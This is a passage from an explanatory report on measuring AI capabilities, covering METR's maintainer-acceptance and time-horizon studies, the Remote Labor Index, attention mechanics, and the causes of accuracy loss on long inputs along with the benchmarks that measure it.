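The adjusted acceptance rate also rose more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 points a year. This doesn't by itself show that practical gains lag behind test gains, because a similar difference would appear if the acceptance rate had stayed a fixed share of the score. The oldest model passed the tests on about 32 percent of the problems and the newest on about 66 percent. At a constant 58 percent of the score, the adjusted acceptance rate would have risen from about 18 to 38 percent. Both rates would have roughly doubled, but the acceptance rate would have gained 20 points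 in fifteen months and the score 34, a difference of about 11 points a year. METR calls the evidence on trends weak, and the measured difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that led the field at their release.

Maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code.

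The calculation assumes that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified casts doubt on this, because many of the tests it examined rejected correct work. If maintainers would accept a share b of the failed solutions, the formula becomes

A = sa + (1 − s)b

Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems for METR and found valid ones for only one problem, though METR had not chosen the sample at random. Even with b = 0.10, the adjusted gap would shrink only from 24 to about 18 points. The 68 percent baseline is a larger source of uncertainty. It is based on 47 solutions, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error margins don't include.

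The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Acceptance rates may be quite different for models from late 2026, but a benchmark score will still overstate how much of a model's work is usable whenever the tests check less than the user does.

### Measuring ability in human time

METR's best-known measure avoids percentages on a test. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

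p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, T is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = T the chance is one half. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself can run.

In the maintainer study, METR calculated two horizons for each model, one counting a solution as a success if it passed the tests and the other only if a maintainer accepted it.

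| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for current models. SWE-bench tasks also cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extend the curves beyond its data. METR is confident in the difference in level but draws no conclusion about the trend.

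A 24-point gap in success rate can become a sixfold gap in time because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 60 percent of fifteen-minute tasks and loses 10 points each time the length doubles. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 30 minutes. If stricter grading lowers its success rate by 25 points at every length, the horizon halves two and a half times, to a little over 5 minutes.

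The horizon is defined at 50 percent success, but many users need much higher reliability. With β = 1, the length at which a model succeeds 95 percent of the time is T/19, so a model with a one-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks of up to about three minutes.

The measure also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. This is roughly true of programming but not of work in general, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In the paper's collection of freelance projects, models did no worse on those that had taken professionals longer. They could not do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours.

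The time a task takes a person does not measure how much information it involves. A mathematician can spend a week on a proof that starts from one sentence, while a clerk may need only a few minutes to compare two dates in a thousand-page file. A longer time horizon is therefore not direct evidence that a model handles long context better.

### Paid projects

The freelance projects come from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tries to measure practical work as directly as possible. It contains 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers as samples of past work. They include product designs, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

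An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three human judges compare the result with what the professional delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

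In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects. Many failures were elementary, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for that model, or about 99 projects.

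Better models explain only part of this rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety switched to stronger harnesses, allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent that criticized the work until it improved. But the increase from 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 to 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's table came after those changes.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 percent. For one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this, and the AI judge could not reliably operate 3D software. Work that is hard to automate can therefore be hard to grade automatically,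 which helps explain why so few benchmarks include it.

The automation rate rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months, so practical ability has not stalled, at least for this kind of work. Practical gains can also outpace test gains. Between Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the automation rate nearly doubled, from 21.3 to 41.3 percent, while the score on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, rose from 45.5 to 49.1 percent, and the score on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rose from 87.2 to 89.3 percent. Mowshowitz calls the gain in automation large and important, though he expects most everyday users to notice little difference between the two models.

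Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on 59 percent of the projects. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to a client or being part of a team, and every brief contains enough information to finish the job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham argue that progress on such tests should go along with real usefulness, but that even a very high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession.

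Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which includes some of what the index omits, such as gathering the context for a task. The test has 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent on the scoring guide (Hong, Burnham and Bye). A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Eleven tasks at one research organization are a small sample, but the results are consistent with the index. Models now do much of the work on many tasks but often leave something for a person to fix.

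The index is a poor measure of how well models handle long context. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the early failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a drawing or playing a game. Models could have improved greatly at checking their work without getting any better at using a long document.

### Why the shape of a curve can mislead

The sixteenfold jump on the Remote Labor Index could come from a much smaller improvement in models' ability to meet each requirement of a project. Suppose a project has ten requirements, a model meets each with probability q, and the client accepts the work only if all ten are met. If the requirements are independent, the chance of acceptance is q^10. Increasing q from 0.69 to 0.915 then raises acceptance from about 2.5 to 41 percent. If q improved steadily, acceptance would stay near zero for a long time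 and then rise quickly.

Mazeika and colleagues found evidence of such hidden progress in 2025. Besides measuring the automation rate, they had judges compare pairs of AI results and say which came closer to completing the project. Newer models generally won these comparisons, even though almost none of their work was good enough to accept and the automation rate stayed near zero.

Tests made up of many separate questions have a similar problem, because the score depends on how difficult the questions are. In a standard model from educational testing, which Desai and colleagues also use, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty d is

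P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

The table applies this to two invented tests. On the uneven test, half the questions have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 10. On the even test, equal numbers have difficulty 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Ability rises by the same amount from each column to the next.

| Ability (θ) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on uneven test | 25% | 44% | 49% | 51% | 56% | 75% | 94% |
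| Score on even test | 11% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 75% | 89% | 98% |

On the uneven test, the score barely changes between ability 4 and ability 6, although half the marks are still available. In that range, the model can answer the easy questions but not yet the hard ones. On the even test, the same improvement adds 16 points. A researcher with only the uneven test would report a plateau followed by a surge, both caused by the choice of questions.

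Researchers can correct this distortion only if they know how difficult the questions are for models, and the GPQA results show that difficulty for humans is a poor substitute. The unit of ability in the table is also a convention of the formula. Hours and dollars have a clearer meaning, but going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might still be a larger or smaller advance than going from ten-hour to twenty-hour tasks.

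A flat score on a fixed test is evidence that models have stopped improving only if the test has questions just beyond what they can already do. The evidence is stronger if several tests with different questions stay flat over the same period, or if direct comparisons of the models' work also show no improvement. Rising scores are easier to interpret. An uneven scale can exaggerate an improvement, but it can't produce a large rise without any improvement in ability, provided the questions, grading and harness stay the same and nothing has leaked.

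## How a model reads a long text and why length can cost accuracy

Whether models face a lasting limit on long inputs depends on how they read text and where they can lose information. Nearly all large language models are transformers or variants of them. A transformer uses an operation called attention to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones.

### Attention step by step

A transformer represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, it multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to determine which tokens are relevant to each other, and the values carry the information that passes between tokens.

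To update one token, the model does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's query q with the key k_j of every token j up to that point. This gives a score s_j = q·k_j / √d, where d is the length of the key.
2. It turns the scores into weights, w_j = e^(s_j) / Σ_m e^(s_m). This function is called softmax, and its weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and adds the total to the token's vector.

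If a user asks when a supplier signed a contract, attention might give most of the weight to the words around the date, which adds information about the date to the vector used to produce the answer. A token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, because the model writes from left to right. Each layer runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with different matrices.

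### Attention dilution

Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose that one token is relevant and that its score exceeds the scores of n equal distractors by a. Its weight is then

w = e^a / (e^a + n)

With a lead of a = 10, e^a is about 22,000. Among 10,000 distractors, the relevant token gets a weight of about 0.69 and supplies most of what the head passes on. Among a million distractors, its weight falls to only 0.02, a loss called attention dilution. Restoring the weight to 0.69 requires a lead of about 14.6. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the required lead grows with the logarithm of n. Each hundredfold increase in text therefore adds another 4.6 to the required lead.

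This toy case leaves out a lot. Dilution is milder when most of a long file scores far below the relevant token, and worse when a few near-copies score almost as high. A real model also has many heads in many layers, so early layers can mark a passage in ways that help later layers find it. Training can also teach a model to score the relevant token further above the others.

However, training can't remove dilution from a standard transformer altogether. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that a model with a finite vocabulary has a fixed maximum spread δ between its highest and lowest scores. No token can then have a weight above e^δ / n, which approaches zero as n grows. A claim of a permanent ceiling needs this kind of argument about mechanism, but the proof doesn't establish the length at which dilution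 becomes a problem. On about 4,000 tokens of code, the heads of Google's small Gemma 7B model had an average spread of 5.8. A head with that spread can give one token at most about 8 percent of its weight. But the largest spread was 32.7, enough for a head to put almost all its weight on one token among a million.

The proof also assumes that the score formula stays the same at every length. A developer can instead multiply all scores by s·log n, where s is a constant. The weight in the toy case then becomes 1 / (1 + n^(1−sa)), which no longer falls as n grows if sa is greater than 1. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) identifies this logarithmic rate as the one at which attention stays on a few tokens and still depends on their content. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one factor can't suit every head. For example, sharper attention would hinder a head that needs to average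 over many tokens.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a working model. They trained a small model of 0.6 billion parameters to read 256 documents at a time and name the one that answers a question, then tested it on up to 10,000 documents, or roughly a million tokens. In one layer, the right document's contribution was 0.91 times the size of the attention output with 500 documents, but only 0.01 times with 10,000. The total output shrank by only about a third, so material from the wrong documents had replaced the right document's contribution.

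On HotpotQA questions, the model's accuracy fell from 97.0 to 0.5 percent. Some of that drop would occur without dilution, because a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. Gollapudi and colleagues measured this effect with a conventional search model that encodes each document separately, so the documents never compete for attention. Its accuracy fell only from 99.0 to 79.5 percent. Logarithmic scaling raised the language model's accuracy at 10,000 documents to 56.8 percent, and passing only the 256 best-matching documents to the later layers raised it to 78.5 percent. Reducing the competition for attention recovered nearly all of the loss that the harder search did not explain. On MS MARCO, another question set, even the search model fell to 20.2 percent, so a low score at a million tokens is not by itself evidence of dilution.

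Models also give attention to tokens that carry no useful content. Attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing is relevant, so attention heads learn to put the surplus on the first few tokens, known as attention sinks. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that after ordinary fine-tuning, only 13.5 percent of attention went to the content of a 4,096-token sample. A modified training method raised this to 41.4 percent. But more attention to content does not necessarily produce better answers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that shrinking the sinks and improving retrieval are distinct achievements that researchers should measure separately.

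### Position encoding

The score formula above takes no account of word order. A model needs to know whether the supplier sued the client or the client sued the supplier, so developers add a position encoding. The most common one is rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, each of which defines an arrow on a dial, and turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position i and a key at position j, one pair adds

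r cos(φ + ω(i − j))

to the score. Here r and φ depend on the content of the two tokens, and ω is the pair's speed of rotation. The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens, not on where they are in the text.

Some pairs turn quickly and others very slowly. Suppose a slow pair needs 48,000 tokens for a full turn. If a model is trained on 8,000-token texts, that pair turns by at most 60 degrees during training. At a distance of 16,000 tokens it turns by 120 degrees, an angle the model has not learned to interpret.

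Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* that the failure can be abrupt. They trained small models of 345 million parameters on 8,192-token texts and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of trials in which models with ordinary attention retrieved a single planted fact. All four versions scored 100 percent at the training length.

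| Version | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoPE, rescaled with YaRN | 99 | 92 | 74 | 44 |
| Slow rotations removed | 99 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| Slow rotations removed, scores sharpened with length | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

YaRN slows the slower rotations so that longer distances produce angles that occurred in training, and also sharpens attention slightly. Hu and colleagues applied it without any retraining. The two bottom rows separate the causes. Removing the slow rotations eliminates the unfamiliar angles, but accuracy still collapses by 64K. Sharpening the attention scores then restores it, which suggests that dilution is the remaining cause.

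Even with both changes, accuracy on a harder task, following a variable through a series of assignments, fell from 54 percent at 8K to 6 percent at 128K. The models were tiny, and 5 percent of their training samples resembled the test tasks, so the figures do not apply to commercial models.

In the same study, one model without position encoding still learned to infer positions, but training on short texts made it worse at long ones. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average accuracy rose from 82.3 to 88.7 percent at 8K but fell from 42.0 to 1.0 percent at 128K.

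To extend a model's context window, developers usually train it mostly on short sequences, then adjust the position encoding if necessary and continue training on longer ones. MPT-30B, for example, was trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 tokens and then on 50 billion in sequences of 8,192 (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Lost in the Middle*). Long distances between tokens therefore make up a small part of a model's training.

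They would be rare even without such a schedule. A text of L tokens contains L − i pairs of tokens that are i apart. In a text of 2,048 tokens, neighbouring tokens occur 2,047 times, but only one pair is 2,047 apart. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, added these counts over a whole training set:

f(i) = Σ_s max(|s| − i, 0)

where |s| is the length of text s. If every text filled a 2,048-token window, distances of 1,536 or more would account for about 6 percent of the pairs. In SlimPajama, a widely used training set that also contains many shorter texts, they accounted for less than 5 percent.

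An and colleagues then trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters, one with a 2,048-token window and one with 4,096. They measured usable length as the longest input in which a model could find at least two of four planted numbers. The model with the larger window reached a usable length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But by the time each model reached a usable length of 1,280 tokens, that distance had occurred roughly 100 billion times in its training. The number of times a distance occurred in training thus predicted success better than window size or total training.

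They also tested a remedy on existing models, relabelling distant tokens with smaller distances that had been more common in training. Without further training, this raised the average score of seven open models by 18 points on the four-number test. The models could evidently use distant text, but the rare position labels had obstructed this. Most open models in 2024 had a usable length of less than half their training length. This may not hold for later models, because developers can change the proportion of long texts in training.

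### Lost in the middle

Liu and colleagues showed that accuracy depends on where the relevant text is. They gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They moved that passage from the beginning to the end of the input and left everything else the same.

Accuracy was highest when the relevant passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points, and at its lowest it was below the 56.1 percent the model scored with no passages. The inputs were only a few thousand tokens long, so extreme length was not the cause. Versions of the same models with larger context windows did no better on inputs that fit in both windows.

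Liu and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **The question comes too late.** A token can't draw on later tokens, so the model reads the passages without knowing the question. Putting the question both before and after the data gave near-perfect results when the task was to look up a random code in a list. It barely changed the results with Wikipedia passages.
- **Training to follow instructions teaches the model to favour the beginning.** MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve before this training as well.
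- **The cause is reading in one direction.** Flan-UL2, whose input stage lets tokens draw on later ones, varied by only 1.9 points with position at lengths it had trained on. On longer inputs it also did worse in the middle.

Later work traced part of the effect to the architecture. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that the U-shape exists before training begins. A small example uses four tokens and two layers, and assumes that each token in an untrained model gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token. The first token reaches the last directly and also through tokens 2 and 3, which have already absorbed part of the first. The last token has only one route to itself through attention, but each layer also adds its result to the token's existing vector, which preserves a copy of the token's own information. The table shows how much each token contributes to the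 last token's final vector in this example.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Attention added to the existing vector | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The bottom row is already U-shaped. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) describes position encoding as a third influence that interacts with these two.

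Training may remove a tendency that an untrained model has, and Chowdhury does not claim otherwise. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the loss of accuracy in the middle of long inputs to training data that does not teach a model that any position may matter. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers lay in short segments anywhere in inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens greatly reduced this loss.

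Models sometimes have more trouble with the beginning of a text than with the middle. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the end, and often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the beginning. An and colleagues also found most failures in the first third of the text, which is farthest from the question. Too little training on such long distances would explain that pattern. "Lost in the middle" therefore describes some models from 2023 well, but which part of a text a model uses least depends on its training and the length of the input.

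### When the model has found the right text

Length can also make a model worse at using relevant text that it has retrieved. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler into short problems, between the information and the question. They separately asked the models to recite the problem. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions without error, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2 percent.

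To find out why, Du and colleagues removed possible causes one at a time. They replaced the filler with blank spaces, which contain nothing to mislead a model, and accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that it received no attention weight. This rules out dilution, because attention is spread only over the problem, and leaves distance as the main difference. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 19.6 points on school mathematics and by 50 points on adding three variables. The result fits An and colleagues' account of poorly trained distances, but such a large masked gap is an unusual input that may have disrupted the model.

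In another version, the blank spaces came before the whole problem, so the distance between the information and the question did not change. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral-7B. Both models use rotary encoding, in which shifting both parts by the same amount does not change the attention scores between them. The spaces more likely lowered accuracy by taking up some of the models' attention.

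Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics. The figures for Claude are hard to trust because they are identical for two unrelated tasks. Length alone therefore doesn't greatly reduce accuracy in every transformer, even among older models.

When a model can find the right text but uses it badly, a simple remedy is to have it copy out the relevant part and then solve the problem from the copy alone. On math problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. A harness can automate this, although the model then can't use anything the copy leaves out.

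A long text can also lead newer models that reason at length before answering to reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics and science questions, and every model they tested shortened its reasoning. On hard science questions, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning from 10,762 to 3,711 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent. Gemini 3 Flash Preview shortened its reasoning by 16 percent, but its accuracy stayed at 89.6 percent.

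The models understood the task, since they dismissed the Shakespeare as irrelevant in their written reasoning and went on to the problem. Most of the lost reasoning would have come after the first candidate answer, when a model normally checks its work. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from one model, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model generate 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 46 percent of cases with 16,000 tokens of filler in the window, and in 21 percent without the filler. Even a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened one model's reasoning by 18 percent. The shortening looks more like a behavior learned in training than a limit of attention, but prompts and additional training did little to correct it.

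### What a longer training window costs

Training on longer texts could reduce any errors caused by undertrained distances, but it can also weaken other abilities, as Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi found in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (August 2026). They trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on books, with context windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. They trained all models of a given size on the same number of tokens and for the same number of steps.

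They then tested the models on short inputs. Accuracy on language-understanding and multiple-choice questions rose with the length of the training window up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined. The models predicted ordinary text best with a window of about 8,192 tokens. The same pattern appeared with two other position encodings.

The researchers propose that a model can reduce its training error either by storing knowledge in its parameters or by looking it up in the window. When the window contains more useful text, storing knowledge is less necessary. In a control experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers filled long windows with shuffled 512-token pieces from different books, which kept the length but removed useful distant text. Both the initial gain and the later decline disappeared.

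A second experiment varied the usefulness of the text instead of its length. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. Models trained with documents on the subject of the question did better when tested with supporting documents but worse with none, and misleading documents led them to wrong answers more often. When all eight test documents were irrelevant, models trained with relevant ones scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower than models trained with irrelevant ones.

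A model that learns to rely on its context window may be better for a person who always supplies the relevant file. The study also measured how far performance on short inputs drops when models are trained with longer windows, but did not test whether those windows improve the reading of long inputs. The models trained from scratch were far smaller than commercial ones and used only 10 billion training tokens, so the best window for a large model may be much longer. Still, the trade-off could help explain uneven progress, because a developer that trains a model for longer inputs may lower its scores on benchmarks, most of which are short.

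### Memory and cheaper attention

Long windows are also expensive to run. Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so reading ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. To avoid recalculating keys and values for each new token, the model stores them in a cache. The cache needs

2 × layers × key-value heads × dimension × bytes per number

for each token, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A million tokens therefore take about 328 GB, which would fill more than four graphics processors with 80 GB each. If the model has 70 billion parameters, its weights take only 140 GB. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each long conversation needs its own cache.

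Using eight key-value heads already saves memory. Models of this size often have 64 query heads, and giving each one its own keys and values would take 2.6 TB. Developers reduce memory use further in three main ways.

**Sparse attention** uses only part of the text at each step. One design, HiLS, divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens and selects 32 of them in each layer, along with the most recent 512 tokens. The model reads about 2,500 tokens per step regardless of the text's length. This reduces computation and limits dilution, but the model can't use blocks it doesn't select. It must also store the whole cache, since a later step may need any part of it.

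Hu and colleagues compared HiLS with another sparse design, Native Sparse Attention, using the same position encoding without slow rotations for both. Attention stayed about equally concentrated in the two designs. At 64,000 tokens, HiLS ranked the block containing the planted fact among its top eight in at least one layer in 98 percent of trials, compared with 34 percent for Native Sparse Attention. HiLS still retrieved 99 percent of single facts at 512,000 tokens, 64 times its training length, while Native Sparse Attention retrieved only 25 percent at 32,000. Several of the researchers had helped create HiLS, so an independent comparison would be useful. Even a good selector may struggle when an answer depends on the whole text, because 32 blocks can't cover 400 invoices at once.

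**Compressed attention** keeps a smaller version of the cache. Storing each number in one byte instead of two reduces the cache from 328 GB to 164 GB but loses some precision. Merging every 64 tokens into one key and value would reduce the 328 GB to about 5 GB. A merged entry may preserve the topic of a passage but lose an exact price or date, so merging suits summaries better than exact lookup. Native Sparse Attention therefore uses compressed blocks alongside selected original tokens.

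**Linear attention** replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. In its simplest form, the model updates a table S for each token by adding the product of its value v and key k, and reads it with a query q:

S ← S + v kᵀ, output = S q

With the dimensions above, the tables take 128 × 128 × 2 bytes for each of 640 heads, or about 21 MB, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million. But a table of this size can hold at most 128 key-value pairs without interference. Beyond that, new entries blur old ones, and the model can't go back to the original text. *SEMA* (2025) points to evidence, partly from image tasks, that linear attention also spreads its weight over irrelevant items faster than softmax does.

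A developer can combine these methods and keep ordinary attention in some layers. If one layer in four keeps a full cache, the total shrinks from 328 GB to 82 GB, plus a small amount for the linear layers. The model can still use those 20 full-cache layers to look up exact wording, but it has fewer chances to find the right passage and combine it with others.

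## Finding facts in a long text

Researchers usually test whether a model can find a fact in a long text by planting one and asking about it, so that they know the right answer. The test is harder when the question's wording is less like that of the planted fact and when more passages in the text resemble it. Early long-context models sometimes failed to find a single out-of-place sentence, and later tests are much harder than that.

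### From one planted sentence to near-copies

The original needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, hides one sentence (the needle) among many essays by Paul Graham (the haystack). The question repeats most of the needle's words, and nothing else in the essays resembles the needle, so the task is close to searching a document for a keyword. By spring 2026, some models had nearly perfect scores on texts of a million tokens. CodingFleet, a company that sells access to models, lists scores of 99 percent for Gemini 3 Deep Think, 96 percent for GPT-5.5 and 78 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These scores are only a rough guide because CodingFleet took them from another website.

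RULER, a benchmark from 2024, has 13 tasks in four groups: retrieval, tracing a chain of references, aggregation and question answering. Mai and Attia used two of the question-answering tasks, in which software mixes the passages needed for an answer with distractors until the input reaches a chosen length. According to the survey *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), only two models stayed above 90 percent on RULER at 128,000 tokens: Jamba 1.5 Large with 95.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 94.4. GPT-4 scored 81.2. These are old models, and an average over 13 tasks doesn't show whether a model lost points on finding facts or on something else.

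NoLiMa removes the wording shared by the question and the needle. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum. To connect the two, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. CodingFleet reports that most models fell below half of their short-text score at only 32,000 tokens, and that GPT-4.1, which has a window of a million tokens, had a usable length of 16,000.

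Chroma objects that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge of this kind, so the test measures knowledge as well as search. This is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores, but a weaker reason to doubt that scores decline as the text gets longer, because a model needs the same knowledge when the text is short.

Multi-round coreference resolution, or MRCR, keeps the shared wording and adds near-copies. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps requesting short pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical. A miniature version might contain these pieces, in this order:

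1. a poem about tapirs
2. a story about tapirs
3. another poem about tapirs
4. a poem about otters
5. a third poem about tapirs

The conversation ends with an instruction such as Mai and Attia's example, "Prepend aYooSG8CQg to the 2nd (1 indexed) poem about tapirs". The correct reply is that code followed by a word-for-word copy of the second tapir poem, item 3. All three tapir poems match the topic equally well, so the model has to track their order as well as find them. The hardest version has eight identical requests, or needles, and the longest conversations run to about a million tokens.

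A reply without the code scores zero. Otherwise, a standard function in the Python programming language compares the reply with the correct text:

similarity = 2M / T

Here M is the number of characters in matching stretches and T is the total number of characters in both texts. If the correct poem has 800 characters and the model copies the first 600 and then stops, it scores 2 × 600 / 1,400 = 0.86.

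A wrong poem usually gets a little credit too, since two poems on one subject share some phrases, so the average score differs from the share of questions answered correctly. If right poems scored 1 and wrong ones 0.10, an average of 74 percent would mean that about 71 percent of the answers were right. A model that copied one of the eight poems at random would score at least 12.5 percent on average, so scores in the teens are close to guessing.

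### Context rot

In July 2025, Chroma published tests of whether input length alone makes models less accurate at easy tasks. The tests covered 18 models, all now old, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and members of the Qwen3 family. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model has less to read. It released its code so that others could repeat the experiments.

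Most of the experiments extend the needle test. Chroma used two haystacks, Graham's essays and a collection of research papers, and wrote one question and eight needles for each. It tested eight text lengths and 11 needle positions, and made 194,480 model calls in total. These calls used only two questions and 16 needles, so the results may depend on those particular sentences.

Chroma first varied how closely the needle resembled the question. It measured this with embedding models, which turn texts into vectors that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The similarity score was the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, averaged over five embedding models. Similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers.

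In short texts, the better models answered correctly even when needle and question had little in common. As the text grew, accuracy fell for all needles, but faster for the dissimilar ones. Only the amount of filler had changed, so the questions can't have been too hard. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in the "lost in the middle" experiments of 2023.

Chroma then added distractors. The question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the needle gave the answer, to write every week. The four distractors described advice from a college professor, the *worst* advice from the college classmate, advice from a high school classmate, and advice the narrator no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and these differences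 grew as the text got longer.

The models also failed in different ways. Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently. People who use these models for work may care more about this difference than about the scores, because a wrong answer is harder to notice than a missing one.

The surrounding text had less predictable effects. In Graham's essays, models found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing, presumably because a sentence on another subject stands out. In the research papers, the needle's subject hardly mattered. Chroma tested only these two topics and doesn't draw a general conclusion from them.

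Accuracy was consistently higher across the 18 models when Chroma shuffled all the sentences of the haystack than when it left the essays intact. This is surprising, because a planted sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma offers no explanation. If the effect is general, tests that use jumbled filler overstate how well models handle real documents, which are coherent.

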